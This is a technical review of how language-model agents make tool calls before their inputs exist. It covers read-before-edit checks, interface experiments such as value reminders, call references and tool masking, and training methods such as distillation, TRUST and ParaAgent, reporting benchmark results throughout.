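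The error can come too late, though, because the documentation also allows the harness to run the calls in any order. Suppose Claude issues calls to copy a file and delete the original in the same turn. If the deletion runs first, the copy returns the error, and repeating it won't bring the file back. Turning off parallel calls avoids this but requires more turns.

Some developers try to state the order in the tool list instead. In *Parallel tool calling where there is an ordering dependency*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer recommends using the description of the later function, B, to instruct the model never to call B without a result from function A, and never to call B in parallel with other tools. The reply includes no test results, so it shows only that at least one developer thought the problem warranted a specific instruction.

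### Rules that require reading before editing

Coding harnesses often require an agent to read an existing file before changing it. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this rule in its prompt and enforces it in its file tools, which refuse to edit or overwrite a file that the agent hasn't read in the current session. The model receives the refusal as a tool result, so it can read the file and try again.

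The rule matters more for the harness's `write_file` tool than for its `edit_file` tool. `edit_file` replaces one exact piece of text with another, so an agent that guesses the old text will usually get an error anyway. `write_file` can replace a whole file without the agent knowing what was in it. Without the rule, an agent could overwrite code it had never seen, and no error would reveal the violation.

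A file can also change after the agent has read it, for instance when another program reformats the code. The harness built by Fan and colleagues detects this by comparing fingerprints of the file's contents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compares the time of the last change with the time of the last read, according to Finisky's *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*. An edit based on an old version is closer to a wrong-value error than to a dependency violation.

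What counts as reading a file can vary. Under the instructions for agents in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), a search result showing a few lines isn't enough, and the agent must read the relevant section before editing. An agent that copies the exact text from a search result may have everything `edit_file` needs and still break this rule. The instructions also require agents to read each file or section only once unless it changes, so an agent has to remember what it has read.

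Fan and colleagues also tested their harness without its file tools, so agents did everything through the Bash command line. This removed the read-before-edit check. On a set of GitHub issues, the success rate rose from 65.8 to 69.4 per cent for Nemotron-3 550B but fell from 68.6 to 45.4 per cent for Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B. The change also removed other tools, tracking and automatic code checks, so the results don't isolate the effect of the read-before-edit check.

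The smallest model in that experiment, Nemotron-3 30B, kept calling tools that were no longer on its list, and these calls ended 66 per cent of its Bash-only runs on a set of command-line tasks. These are schema errors, which a weak model can still make often when its tool list doesn't match what it learned in training.

### How often agents break the rule

Rhizome Lab's *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* covers one developer's 31-hour session in December 2025, with 3,853 tool calls. Nine calls failed because the agent hadn't yet read the file, and another two failed because the file had changed since the agent read it.

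The session included 990 calls to the Edit tool and 253 to Write, so the nine errors amount to 0.7 per cent of all attempts to change a file. All nine are logged as Write errors, and if that is correct, the rate for Write was 3.6 per cent. Both figures probably understate how often the agent broke the rule when it had the chance, because creating a new file doesn't require reading it, and once the agent has read a file, it can make many edits without risking this error. A better denominator would be the number of existing files that the agent changed, which the analysis doesn't include.

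The analysis also doesn't show whether the agent failed to read the files or put the read and the write in the same turn. It describes almost every turn as having a single call, but the session had 3,853 tool calls and only 3,716 model responses, so some responses must have contained more than one.

A drop in reads per edit isn't by itself evidence of violations. gu-log's *17,871 Thinking Blocks Later* (2026) describes a developer's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, in which reads per edit fell from 6.6 in late January to 2.0 in mid-March. The developer took this as a sign that Claude was doing less research before making changes. But the session that Rhizome Lab analysed had only 0.65 reads per edit, and very few of its edits broke the rule. An agent can read a file once and edit it ten times without a violation, or read six files and then edit a seventh that it hasn't read.

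According to gu-log, an Anthropic engineer attributed the decline to changes in how long the model thinks before acting, including a lower default effort setting in early March. Anthropic later reversed that default. Anthropic also described a separate change on 26 March that dropped Claude's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model no longer had access to its reasons for previous edits and calls. That change came too late to explain the drop by mid-March, but it shows that a harness can remove part of the record a model uses to track its work.

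Larger logs exist, but privacy limits their use for this question. SyFI Lab's *TraceLab* (2026) collects sessions from a university lab's daily use of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Claude sessions alone include about 64,000 calls to Read and 37,000 to Edit. SyFI Lab publishes an error rate for each tool, but before release it removes the calls' inputs and outputs, which contain the filenames and error messages. An outside researcher can therefore see that an edit failed but not whether the agent had read the file.

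## Experiments that change the interface

A log can show that a call came too early, but it rarely shows the reason. The model might have failed to track which values it had, misidentified which tools need another tool's output, or made the call without waiting for a result. Researchers can test these explanations by keeping the model and task the same and changing only the interface, which is the input the model receives and the calls the harness accepts. For example, if repeating the known values reduces violations, poor tracking probably caused some of them.

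### Repeating the known values

Maekawa and colleagues ran this test on FuncBenchGen, their benchmark of functions with meaningless names. Normally, each function returns only its own output. In the modified version, it also returns a list repeating every value already established in the trajectory, including wrong values from faulty calls.

On tasks that needed five functions, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5 to 81.3 per cent. The design implies 80 runs per version (four depths, four numbers of connected distractors and five graphs for each combination), so the percentages correspond to 50 and 65 successes. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained or lost a little. The pattern was similar on tasks that needed ten functions.

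The list doesn't show which output belongs in which input, so GPT-5 must have been able to work that out in the 15 or so extra tasks it solved. This supports the view that it had been losing or overlooking values. But the reminder could also have helped by making the result longer, which might make GPT-5 more careful, as unrelated functions on the tool list may have done. A control that returned an equally long but useless list would test this.

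Maekawa and colleagues designed the reminder to reduce both dependency violations and wrong-value errors, and they attribute the gain to fewer errors in how models use variables. Their software labels every faulty call by error type, but they report only success rates for the test with the reminder, so the results don't show which type of error fell.

Listing the known values could have reduced either type of error. The list makes a missing value easier to notice, which could stop the model from calling a function too early. It also shows the model the correct value, which could prevent a wrong-value error. Dependency violations were the more common error in the main experiment, but the extra successes could still have come from fixing a small number of wrong values.

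Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped after about one call in the tasks it failed, so a reminder would have had almost nothing to repeat. Its weak result is therefore little evidence about how well it keeps track of values. Qwen3 averaged 6.1 calls in the five-function tasks it failed in the main experiment. If it behaved the same way in this test, it had values to lose track of, but the reminder still didn't help much. It may have been misreading which function's output each function needs.

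GPT-5 still failed about 15 of the 80 tasks. The reminder doesn't stop a model from inventing a value or putting a known value in the wrong place, and it repeats wrong values along with right ones. It is easy to add to a real system because the harness just appends a list to each result. But the harness would also have to remove outdated values, or it would keep reminding the model of, for example, an expired hotel offer.

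### Less reasoning before each call

Maekawa and colleagues also reduced GPT-5's reasoning from the default "medium" to "minimal". On five-function tasks without distractors, it still solved more than 50 per cent, compared with 80 per cent at the default setting. With distractors, it solved less than 20 per cent, however they were connected. At the default setting, it had solved roughly 57 per cent even with connected distractors.

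A five-function task takes five correct calls with or without distractors, so the model has the same number of necessary values to track. The distractors mainly add functions to compare. The much steeper drop with distractors therefore suggests that GPT-5 uses a lot of its reasoning to work out which functions supply inputs to which others. Tracking could still be part of the problem, because a model that calls distractors also collects irrelevant values. Reasoning less could also make a model more likely to put dependent calls in the same turn. Maekawa and colleagues don't break down the errors for this test either.

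Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, more directly compared the effect of reasoning with that of a written record of the state. Their agent moves files while locks on the files change, so it has to work out from the history which files are currently locked. Reasoning at each step improved its actions. An accurate table of the state didn't reproduce the benefit, and neither did filler text or reasoning written for a different history. Notes from earlier steps helped an agent that wasn't reasoning, but when a later event made a note wrong, the agent hardly adjusted.

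These results suggest that a reminder can't replace reasoning, at least when the state keeps changing. They don't contradict the FuncBenchGen result, because GPT-5 was reasoning at its default level when the reminder helped it. FuncBenchGen is also an easier setting for a reminder, since its correct values never change.

A useful next experiment would be to give GPT-5 the reminder with minimal reasoning, a combination Maekawa and colleagues don't report. If the reminder restored most of the success lost under minimal reasoning, that would suggest the model had mainly been using its reasoning to keep track of values. If it restored little, the model would probably need the reasoning to choose its next call.

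### Prose, schemas and better error messages

If models call tools too early because they misunderstand the instructions, clearer tool descriptions should help. In a pilot study published in March 2026, Sigdel and Baral tested three ways of describing the same tools: ordinary prose, a JSON schema, and a JSON schema with detailed error messages when a call didn't fit it. They generated the prose and the schemas from the same source so that no version contained extra information about the tools.

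The model had to diagnose software problems from logs, performance data, configuration files and code in at most 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Well-formed calls that failed at run time | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Well-formed but unproductive calls | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

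The schemas reduced malformed calls by about 31 per cent, but unproductive calls more than tripled. The schemas mostly turned malformed calls into well-formed calls that achieved nothing. If the three error categories don't overlap, the model made 6.86 faulty calls per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas. The average limit was seven steps, so the model spent almost every step on a faulty call in all three versions.

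The run-time failures are the closest category to dependency violations, since they include calls that need a missing file. The results don't show that schemas eliminated those violations, however. The failures were rare to begin with, and some may have come from misspelt paths rather than skipped steps. The model may also have switched to tools without such requirements.

The bigger problem is the model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with only half a billion parameters. It failed all 276 scored runs, which covered just eight tasks. The runs therefore can't show whether a clearer interface helps an agent succeed, and the model's mistakes may have little in common with those of larger models.

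The detailed error messages did not change any of these averages, but they applied only to malformed calls. When a well-formed call failed because of a missing file, the model received the same fixed message in every version. The study therefore couldn't test whether an error that names the missing step helps a model recover from a dependency violation.

### Naming a result before it exists

A model that writes several dependent calls in one turn normally has to make up the values it doesn't have yet. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, let it write a reference to an earlier call instead. The hotel booking could then look like this, with the calls numbered from 1:

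```json
[
  {"name": "search_hotels",
   "arguments": {"city": "Lisbon"}},
  {"name": "check_availability",
   "arguments": {"hotel_id": "$1.hotels[0].hotel_id",
                 "check_in": "2027-03-12",
                 "check_out": "2027-03-14",
                 "guests": 2}},
  {"name": "book",
   "arguments": {"offer_id": "$2.offer_id",
                 "guest_name": "Ana Reis"}}
]
```

The text `$2.offer_id` means the offer number in the result of the second call. The executor, the part of the harness that runs the calls, uses these references to order the calls. It runs the search, copies the first hotel's ID into the availability check, runs that check, and copies the offer number into `book`. Calls that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. The model receives a separate result for each call.

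References alone wouldn't ensure that a file is created before it is used, because the model may already know the filename. Kovalenko and Redchych handle such state dependencies by having each tool declare what it reads and writes. A tool that updates a calendar event, for example, declares that it reads and writes the event with the given ID. If one call writes to something that a later call reads or writes, the executor keeps them in order. If the ID isn't known yet, the executor assumes the call could affect any event.

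The rules also require the user's confirmation before any call that can't be undone, including one that moves money. If `book` charges Reis's card, the model can call it only in a turn after Reis has agreed.

Yue and colleagues suggested that models break dependencies to save turns. References offer a possible test of this, because a model that can write the whole chain at once has less reason to invent the intermediate values. But Qwen3-4B, the main model in the study, never used references before training, even though the prompt explained that they were available, so changing the interface had no visible effect on how it linked its calls.

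After training on examples that included references, the model solved 99.4 per cent of 498 office tasks when it could use references and 100 per cent when it made one call per turn. Before training, the rates were 52.6 and 50.6 per cent. Training accounts for the improvement, since the model did just as well without references. References made the model faster, with 41 per cent fewer turns containing calls and 25 per cent fewer requests to the model. Kovalenko and Redchych don't report how many value dependencies the model violated with and without references, so the study doesn't show that references prevent violations.

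### What references leave unsolved

A reference can still point to the wrong value. The benchmark NESTful tests nested calls, in which one function's output becomes another's input. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains that to solve its tasks, a model has to choose the right field of each output and connect it to the right argument. Qwen3-4B almost never produced a complete correct sequence on NESTful, before or after training. The trained versions rarely used references to link calls on this benchmark, which Kovalenko and Redchych attribute to training examples that used references only for identifiers and addresses, not for calculated values.

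The model also has to write the reference before it sees the result. In the hotel example, `$1.hotels[0]` selects whichever hotel the search lists first. If the Miramar Garden comes first, the agent books the wrong hotel without inventing anything. The risk may be acceptable when a search can return only one result, but otherwise the model needs to read the list before choosing.

When two calendar events had the same title and only the date showed which one the user meant, the trained model deleted the wrong event in 12 of 29 cases. Choosing an event by its position in a list that hasn't arrived yet could cause this kind of mistake, but Kovalenko and Redchych don't say whether it did.

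References also can't help when the missing information has to come from the user. In some tasks, two contacts had the same first name, and the agent was supposed to ask which one the user meant. The trained model never asked, and when scheduling meetings, it invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 cases.

A missing lookup can be just as hard to catch. In a set of shopping tasks, the agent had to read an order before changing its delivery address. The trained models often skipped that step, and success on these tasks fell from 88 per cent before training to between 38 and 45 per cent after it. An executor can order the calls it receives, but it can't use references to detect a skipped lookup if no argument refers to the lookup's result.

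Some missing values are easier to detect with references. If a turn contains only three calls, an executor can reject `$5.offer_id` before running anything, whereas it would need the history to recognise OF-10000 as invented. It can also stop the chain when an earlier result doesn't contain the requested field. But the executor must stop when it can't resolve a reference. In the agent framework that *EffGen* (2026) describes, an undefined variable in a prompt template triggers a warning, but the run continues with the placeholder still in the text. A booking system like this might receive the text "offer_id" instead of an offer number, and a schema that accepts any string would accept it.

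*OrchDAG* (2025) gives each call a list of the tasks it depends on, in addition to the references in its arguments. This lets a model declare a dependency that involves no value, but the model can also get the list wrong. If a call uses a result from task 3 but lists only task 2, an executor that relies on the list could run the call before task 3 finishes. Working out value dependencies directly from the references avoids this mismatch.

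None of these checks stops the model from writing `offer_id="OF-10000"` instead of a reference. A harness could prevent this by requiring a reference in that field, but it would also need to check that the reference leads to an offer number and not, say, a hotel ID. Kovalenko and Redchych don't test such a rule.

### Showing only the tools that can run

A harness can also leave a tool off the list until its prerequisites exist. In the hotel example, `book` would appear only after an offer existed.

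A call to `book` in the first turn would then name an unlisted tool. This makes the dependency violation a schema error as well, so the harness can block the call by comparing the name with the current list, or use constrained decoding to prevent the model from writing the name. The harness now does the tracking that the model would otherwise have to do.

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested this approach with four real models on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, using tools that returned prepared answers. The table shows four of the paper's six methods for choosing which tools to display.

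| Tools shown at each step | Average number shown | Tasks solved | Wrong tools per task | Premature actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Every tool whose inputs exist | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 | 0.00 |
| Every tool on a shortest route to the goal | 1.90 | 99% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Only the next tool on that route | 1.00 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Showing only the tools whose inputs existed removed the premature actions but reduced success from 83 to 65 per cent. A tool that is ready to run may not help with the task. To move a dentist appointment, for example, an agent has to search for the event and then update it. Hiding the update tool until the search returns an event ID prevents an early update, but it may also make it less clear why the search is needed. The agent might then choose one of the other calendar tools it can see.

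Showing the model only the next necessary tool led to a 99 per cent success rate. Before each step, a program searched for the shortest sequence of tools that would reach the goal and displayed the first one. Because the model only had to call that tool and fill in its arguments, the result mainly shows that the program had the right plan.

Premature actions were rare even when all 100 tools were visible, averaging 0.03 per task, or about 12 in 408 runs. Almost all came from one model, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which averaged 0.11 per task and still solved every task. The count covers only actions such as updating, sending or deleting, so it would miss a premature attempt to read a file.

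Every method in the experiment also gave the model an up-to-date list of the known state at each step, much like the reminder in FuncBenchGen. The list may be one reason there were few premature actions, but the tasks were also short, averaging fewer than three steps. Suresh Babu and Iyer didn't run a version without the list, so its effect is unclear.

The developers of the agent Manus recommend against adding or removing tools during a run unless absolutely necessary. Tool definitions usually come near the beginning of the prompt, so changing them makes the model reprocess everything after them. Earlier calls may also refer to tools that are no longer defined, which the developers found could confuse the model into inventing actions or making schema errors. Their harness keeps the full list in the prompt and uses the current state to block the names of unavailable tools as the model writes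 its call. This gives the same protection against an early call to `book` without changing the list.

### When the declared dependencies are wrong

The harness can show the right tools only if it has information about what each one needs and produces. Matching the types in their schemas isn't enough because, as *Firefly* (2026) points out, two text fields may be unrelated. Its software therefore uses a language model to judge which tools' outputs can serve as inputs to other tools.

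Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, tested these declarations when a language model wrote them. Claude Opus 4.8 received the tools' schemas, with or without further documentation, and listed each tool's inputs and outputs. The researchers used the lists to choose the next tool at 283 steps where they knew the correct one. The harness showed the right tool at 84.1 per cent of the steps, the wrong one at 8.1 per cent and none at 7.8 per cent.

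In one common mistake, several models declared that a calendar search returned a list of events. That description was reasonable, but the update tool needed an event ID. Since no tool was declared to return one, the harness found no path to the update tool. The agent would have been stuck even if the search had returned the correct ID.

Adding records of earlier runs fixed the problem. The records showed which values had become available after each call, and with them the harness chose the right tool at all 283 steps. But most of the records came from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks. A new system wouldn't have such a complete set of examples, and its records could miss conditions that matter only in unusual cases.

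Mistakes can also make the list too permissive. If a developer forgets to declare that `book` needs an offer number, the tool appears too early and the model can again call it without one. This can happen even when the declarations are correct. If `check_availability` finds no free rooms, a harness that relies only on the declarations will still display `book`, so the harness also has to check the actual result.

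StateMirror, by Shan and colleagues, tests whether a file exists before a call that needs it. One advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on a declaration that an earlier tool should have created the file, although somebody still has to specify that the call needs the file.

### Tool Attention and its projected results

*Tool Attention Is All You Need* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) combines preconditions with a search for relevant tools. The model always sees a short summary of every tool. At each turn, the harness selects up to ten tools that seem relevant to the request and whose preconditions hold, and adds their full schemas to the prompt. If the model calls any other tool, the harness rejects the call and returns a list of the available ones.

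Sadani and Kumar tested the system on a simulated collection of 120 tools, mainly to see how much it would shorten the prompt. They counted the tokens in prompts but didn't run the 500 benchmark tasks with a language model. They estimated the other results from the token counts and from published data on other systems.

| Result | All schemas every turn | Tool Attention | How they obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
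| Tokens used for tools, per turn | 47,312 | 2,368 | Measured |
| Share of the prompt useful for the task, at turn 30 | 24% | 91% | Calculated from token counts |
| Tasks solved | About 72% | About 94% | Projected |
| Median time per turn | About 4.2 s | About 2.0 s | Projected |
| Cost per task | About 21 cents | About 3 cents | Projected |

Even the measured saving may be overstated. Sadani and Kumar say the count includes both the summaries and the selected schemas, but they also report that the summaries alone take 4,820 tokens. The count of 2,368 tokens per turn therefore seems to leave the summaries out. Adding them would give about 7,200 tokens per turn, a reduction of 85 per cent instead of the reported 95.

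The estimated benefit of checking preconditions is also a projection. The projected success rate falls from 94.2 to 90.6 per cent if the precondition checks are removed, or to 91.0 per cent if the rule that rejects unselected tools is removed instead. Neither figure is based on observing whether agents make dependency violations.

Sadani and Kumar also report that the harness rejected a call on 2.3 per cent of turns, and that the model chose an available tool on the next turn in 78 per cent of those cases. But they say they didn't evaluate live agents, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They don't explain where the figures came from either, so the figures can't be used as a measured rate of early calls.

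The design would block an early call to `book` if the precondition for `book` were correct. But a precondition in this system can be as broad as "output from any earlier tool whose name begins with `search_`". If `book` had that precondition, a search for hotels would make it available, and the model could still invent the offer number.

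## Experiments that change the training

Changing the training, unlike changing the interface, alters the model itself, so it can show whether a model that normally waits for its inputs can learn to stop waiting. The clearest case comes from the November 2026 study by Kong and colleagues.

### How on-policy distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the tasks itself, and the teacher then scores every token the student wrote. If y is a token and H is everything that came before it, the score is

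A = log p_teacher(y | H) − log p_student(y | H).

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. For example, if the teacher assigns a token a probability of 0.6 and the student assigns it 0.3, the score is about +0.7. If the teacher's probability is 0.01 and the student's is 0.2, the score is about −3.0. The teacher doesn't change, and the update doesn't depend on whether the student completed the task.

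The student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with four billion parameters. Its teacher was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, which Kong and colleagues had first trained by reinforcement learning on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At each step, the agent receives a description of its surroundings and a list of permitted actions, such as going to a cabinet. It is prompted to reason and then take exactly one action by calling a tool. The agent cannot ask anyone for information, so every correct output ends in a tool call.

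### From household tasks to a service desk

The researchers then tested the student on the simulated service desks of τ²-bench, running each of 100 tasks eight times. The table compares four versions of the student. The fourth column shows how often an output that asked the customer for something also contained a tool call.

| Student's training | ALFWorld tasks solved | τ²-bench tasks solved | Requests written alongside a call | τ²-bench runs with a violation |
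|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 41.5% | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| ALFWorld | 85.5% | 6.6% | 94.3% | 55.8% |
| ALFWorld and maths with Python | 83.2% | 34.0% | 25.6% | Not reviewed |
| ALFWorld and τ²-bench | 83.4% | 68.9% | 0.24% | 0% |

Training only on household tasks made the student model much better at them but much worse at customer service. Its success rate fell from 32.5 to 1.9 per cent on airline tasks, from 48.1 to 11.9 per cent on retail tasks and from 39.4 to 3.7 per cent on phone-company tasks.

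The copied-ID example in the first section came from this student. It wrote "Could you please provide your user ID?" and, in the same output, called `get_user_details` with the schema's example ID, `sara_doe_496`. On the same task, the student that had also trained on τ²-bench wrote the same question and ended its turn. The customer replied with the ID `noah_muller_9847`, which the student used for the lookup.

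The harness made the mistake harder to recover from. When an output contains both text and a call, the text stays in the model's history but never reaches the customer, so any question in it goes unanswered. The prompt prohibits combining the two. The ALFWorld student wrote 4,411 outputs with a call that depended on its own unanswered request, about ten per affected run.

The student hadn't copied this behaviour from the teacher. In the same customer-service environments, the teacher solved 46.0 per cent of tasks and made a dependency violation in only 0.38 per cent of runs. But during distillation the teacher scored only household tasks, so it could not correct early account lookups.

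A teacher's scores can also become less useful as a run continues. According to *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026), teachers assign the student's text lower and lower probability over a run, and longer training doesn't fix this. Kong and colleagues don't test whether this decline contributed to the student's behaviour.

### How the researchers found the violations

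Qwen3.8-Max, a language model, reviewed the calls in 800 runs from each of four models: the untrained student, the teacher, the ALFWorld student, and the student trained on both ALFWorld and τ²-bench. For each call, it received the company's policy, the tool schemas, the history and the current output. It didn't receive the name of the model under review, the result of the run or anything that happened after the call. Values that appeared only in a schema example or in the agent's own statements didn't count as supplied by the customer.

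A human annotator independently reviewed 120 of these calls, selected to include violations, non-violations and ambiguous cases, and agreed with the model on 118. The sample wasn't random, so the 98 per cent agreement doesn't measure the labels' overall accuracy. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain the difference between 446 affected runs for the ALFWorld student and four for the untrained one. The affected runs covered 98 of the 100 tasks.

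The violations don't account for every failure. The ALFWorld student failed 747 of its 800 runs, and at least 301 of those contained no detected violation. The untrained student had failed 468 runs, almost all of them without a detected violation.

### Adding other training

The simplest repair was to add customer service to the training, with a second teacher that specialized in it. Kong and colleagues combined 3,000 household prompts with 2,160 from τ²-bench. The student trained on both had no detected violations and scored only about two points lower on ALFWorld than the student trained on household tasks alone. It also solved more customer-service tasks than a student trained only on τ²-bench, which solved 61.1 per cent of them.

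This repair requires developers to know in advance which kinds of task the model will face. Adding a different kind of training, maths problems with a Python tool, helped much less. The student still included a call with about a quarter of its requests and solved fewer τ²-bench tasks than before any training. When the student was trained only on maths with Python, its success on τ²-bench rose to 51.0 per cent, so the harm doesn't come from distillation or tool training in general.

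### Leaving out one token in twenty

The researchers also tried to prevent the damage using only the household tasks. They compared the teacher before and after its own reinforcement learning by calculating, for every token the student wrote,

Δ = log p_after(y | H) − log p_before(y | H).

If the teacher's probability for a token had fallen from 0.2 to 0.02, for example, Δ would be about −2.3. The researchers ranked the tokens in each run by Δ and excluded the lowest 5 per cent from the distillation, because the teacher's training had suppressed these tokens most. They hoped this would remove habits specific to household tasks while keeping the general skills.

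These training runs were shorter than the main one. After ordinary distillation, the student's success rate on τ²-bench was 11.5 per cent. Leaving out the 5 per cent raised it to 29.9 per cent, recovering about 18 of the 30 points lost, and the share of requests written alongside a call fell from 97.1 to 24.3 per cent. The student solved 76.6 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks, fewer than most of the alternatives in the next table.

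Nearly all the excluded tokens were outside the calls, in the text where the student describes the situation and plans its next step. Tokens inside calls were almost never excluded, but the marker that opens a call was excluded 19 per cent of the time, almost four times the average rate. The repair therefore changed what the student learned about planning and starting a call far more than what it learned about filling in arguments.

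Kong and colleagues didn't count dependency violations for the repaired student. Counting outputs that contain both a request and a call is only a rough substitute, because the call may not need the answer to the request. Of the ALFWorld student's outputs that contained both, 88 per cent had a violation, compared with four of the teacher's 14.

### Repairs that didn't work

The researchers compared this method with six other ways to filter the teacher's feedback.

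| What they excluded from the feedback | ALFWorld tasks solved | τ²-bench tasks solved | Requests written alongside a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% of tokens with the lowest Δ (the repair) | 76.6% | 29.9% | 24.3% |
| The markers that open and close a call | 76.3% | 4.9% | 99.4% |
| The markers and everything between them | 79.7% | 3.0% | 99.7% |
| All negative scores | 80.0% | 3.6% | 83.5% |
| The 5% of tokens with the lowest scores | 81.7% | 23.5% | 82.7% |
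| The 2% of tokens with the lowest scores | 83.0% | 5.9% | 99.2% |
| The 5% of tokens whose probability changed least | 85.9% | 17.1% | 83.9% |

The student solved even fewer tasks when feedback on the calls themselves was removed, which suggests that this feedback had not taught it to call too early. Excluding a random 5 per cent of tokens did not prevent the damage either.

The tokens that the repair excluded carried 41 per cent of the total strength of the feedback, so the repair might have worked only by weakening the training. Excluding the 2 per cent of tokens with the lowest scores removed 44 per cent, measured on the same text, but the student then solved fewer τ²-bench tasks than after ordinary distillation. This suggests that weaker training doesn't explain the improvement, but it isn't conclusive because the strength of the feedback could have differed as training continued.

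Some of the failed repairs caused schema errors. When the researchers removed all negative scores, 7,531 of the student's 8,573 readable calls named tools that weren't on the list, such as `call_tool`. When they excluded only the markers, 29 per cent of the calls contained invalid JSON. A harness could reject all of these calls by checking them against the schemas, but that check would not reject the lookup of `sara_doe_496`.

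With three of the alternatives, the student still wrote a call alongside 83 to 84 per cent of its requests. Success rates for these three ranged from 3.6 to 23.5 per cent, so calling too early can't be the only thing that determined success.

### A habit, or a failure to keep track?

The ALFWorld student seems to have learned a bad habit about when to act. Its question suggests that it had identified the right source for the ID, and before training the same model nearly always waited for an answer. The household tasks taught it nothing about customer IDs, but they taught it to write some text and then make a call. At a service desk, a model with that habit could write its question as the text and then call a tool with whatever value it could find.

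Kong and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the student increasingly uses tools to get information even when it has to come from the user. Adding τ²-bench training helped, which also fits this explanation because outputs in that training often have to end with a question.

On maths problems with Python available, the student attempted a tool call in only 11.5 per cent of runs, down from 70.4 per cent before training. Training therefore did not increase its tool use on every task, and if it learned a habit, the habit depends on the kind of task.

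Household training could also have damaged the student's tracking of what the customer had said. Asking for an ID is a common way to start a customer-service conversation, so doing so doesn't prove that the model had checked whether it already had one. To test this, researchers could stop the run just before the lookup and ask the model whether the customer has supplied an ID. If it usually answered correctly, the problem would be its decision to make the lookup. The study doesn't report such a test.

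All the students started from the same four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and their teachers came from the same family. A larger model might or might not keep its household and customer-service habits apart more easily. The size of the drop also depends on the harness, which did not deliver the student's questions to customers. If it had, customers could have answered them, and the student might have recovered more often after its first bad call.

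Other research has found that training without tools can affect how a model uses them. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), reinforcement learning on maths word problems made a model more likely to hallucinate tool use. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), the test for this offered either no tool or only an irrelevant one, so the right response was to make no call. The result therefore isn't evidence about dependency violations, where the tool is suitable but its input is missing.

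### TRUST: rewarding the right decision

Other researchers have tried to train models to wait. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask the user or say that it can't help.

They found that simply rewarding the right choice made the model more confident in its mistakes. They measured confidence by perplexity, which is low when a model considers a text likely. Before training, the perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5 per cent, and after ordinary reinforcement learning the overlap was 70.2 per cent. Their method, TRUST, multiplies the reward for the choice by

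c = σ((P_wrong − P_right) / 0.1),

where P is the average perplexity of the wrong or right decisions and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the model finds both equally likely, c is 0.5. If the wrong decision's perplexity is higher by 0.2, c is about 0.88. The model therefore earns more when it chooses correctly and also finds the right decision more likely than the wrong one. With TRUST, the overlap was 35.3 per cent.

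The table shows the results for a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. The middle column uses the same reward without c.

| Measure | Before training | Without c | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions on When2Call | 69.4% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| Unsupported tool calls on When2Call | 41.5% | 5.7% | 17.8% |
| Wrongly answering directly on When2Call | 17.1% | 24.8% | 5.1% |
| Score on ToolSandbox tasks with insufficient information | 90.8 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
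| Overall score on ToolSandbox | 52.9 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| Berkeley leaderboard tasks with a missing parameter | 35.0% | 25.0% | 45.5% |

The model trained with the reward without c made the fewest unsupported calls and scored best on tasks with insufficient information. But it also used tools too rarely, and its overall ToolSandbox score fell by more than 13 points. A benchmark that counted only unsupported calls would have ranked this model first, because a model can avoid premature calls by not using tools at all.

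TRUST had a cost too. On the Berkeley leaderboard's tasks with long contexts, the model's success rate fell from 51.0 to 34.5 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on whole conversations, adding the new reward at up to two important decisions in each. The baseline was CM2, an existing method that rewards a model for meeting a checklist over the whole conversation. TRUST raised the score on ToolSandbox tasks with insufficient information from 55.6 to 90.7, and success on the leaderboard's missing-parameter tasks from 18.0 to 28.0 per cent.

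In one of those tasks, a user asks the agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company. The baseline model assumes the user means Apple and adds its stock. The user then says the company is Zeta Corp, and the model adds that stock too but leaves Apple's on the list. This is a silent violation, because the tool accepts Apple's stock symbol without an error. The model trained with TRUST asks for the company's name first.

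### ParaAgent: rewarding calls that wait for results

Yue and colleagues trained ParaAgent, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, to make several calls per turn without putting dependent calls in the same turn. They first trained it on 10,906 demonstrations by a group of cooperating agents, then used reinforcement learning on 16,384 tasks. Another language model simulated most of the tools' responses.

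Before ParaAgent runs any tools, it writes a plan that lists the tools, their dependencies and the order of the calls. Part of the reward comes from comparing this plan with the map of tool dependencies described earlier.

| What the reward checks | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent has found every tool in the plan | 0.1 |
| The plan includes every strict dependency and invents none | 0.2 |
| The order of the calls respects the strict dependencies | 0.2 |
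| The share of planned calls that succeed after their prerequisites | 0.5 |

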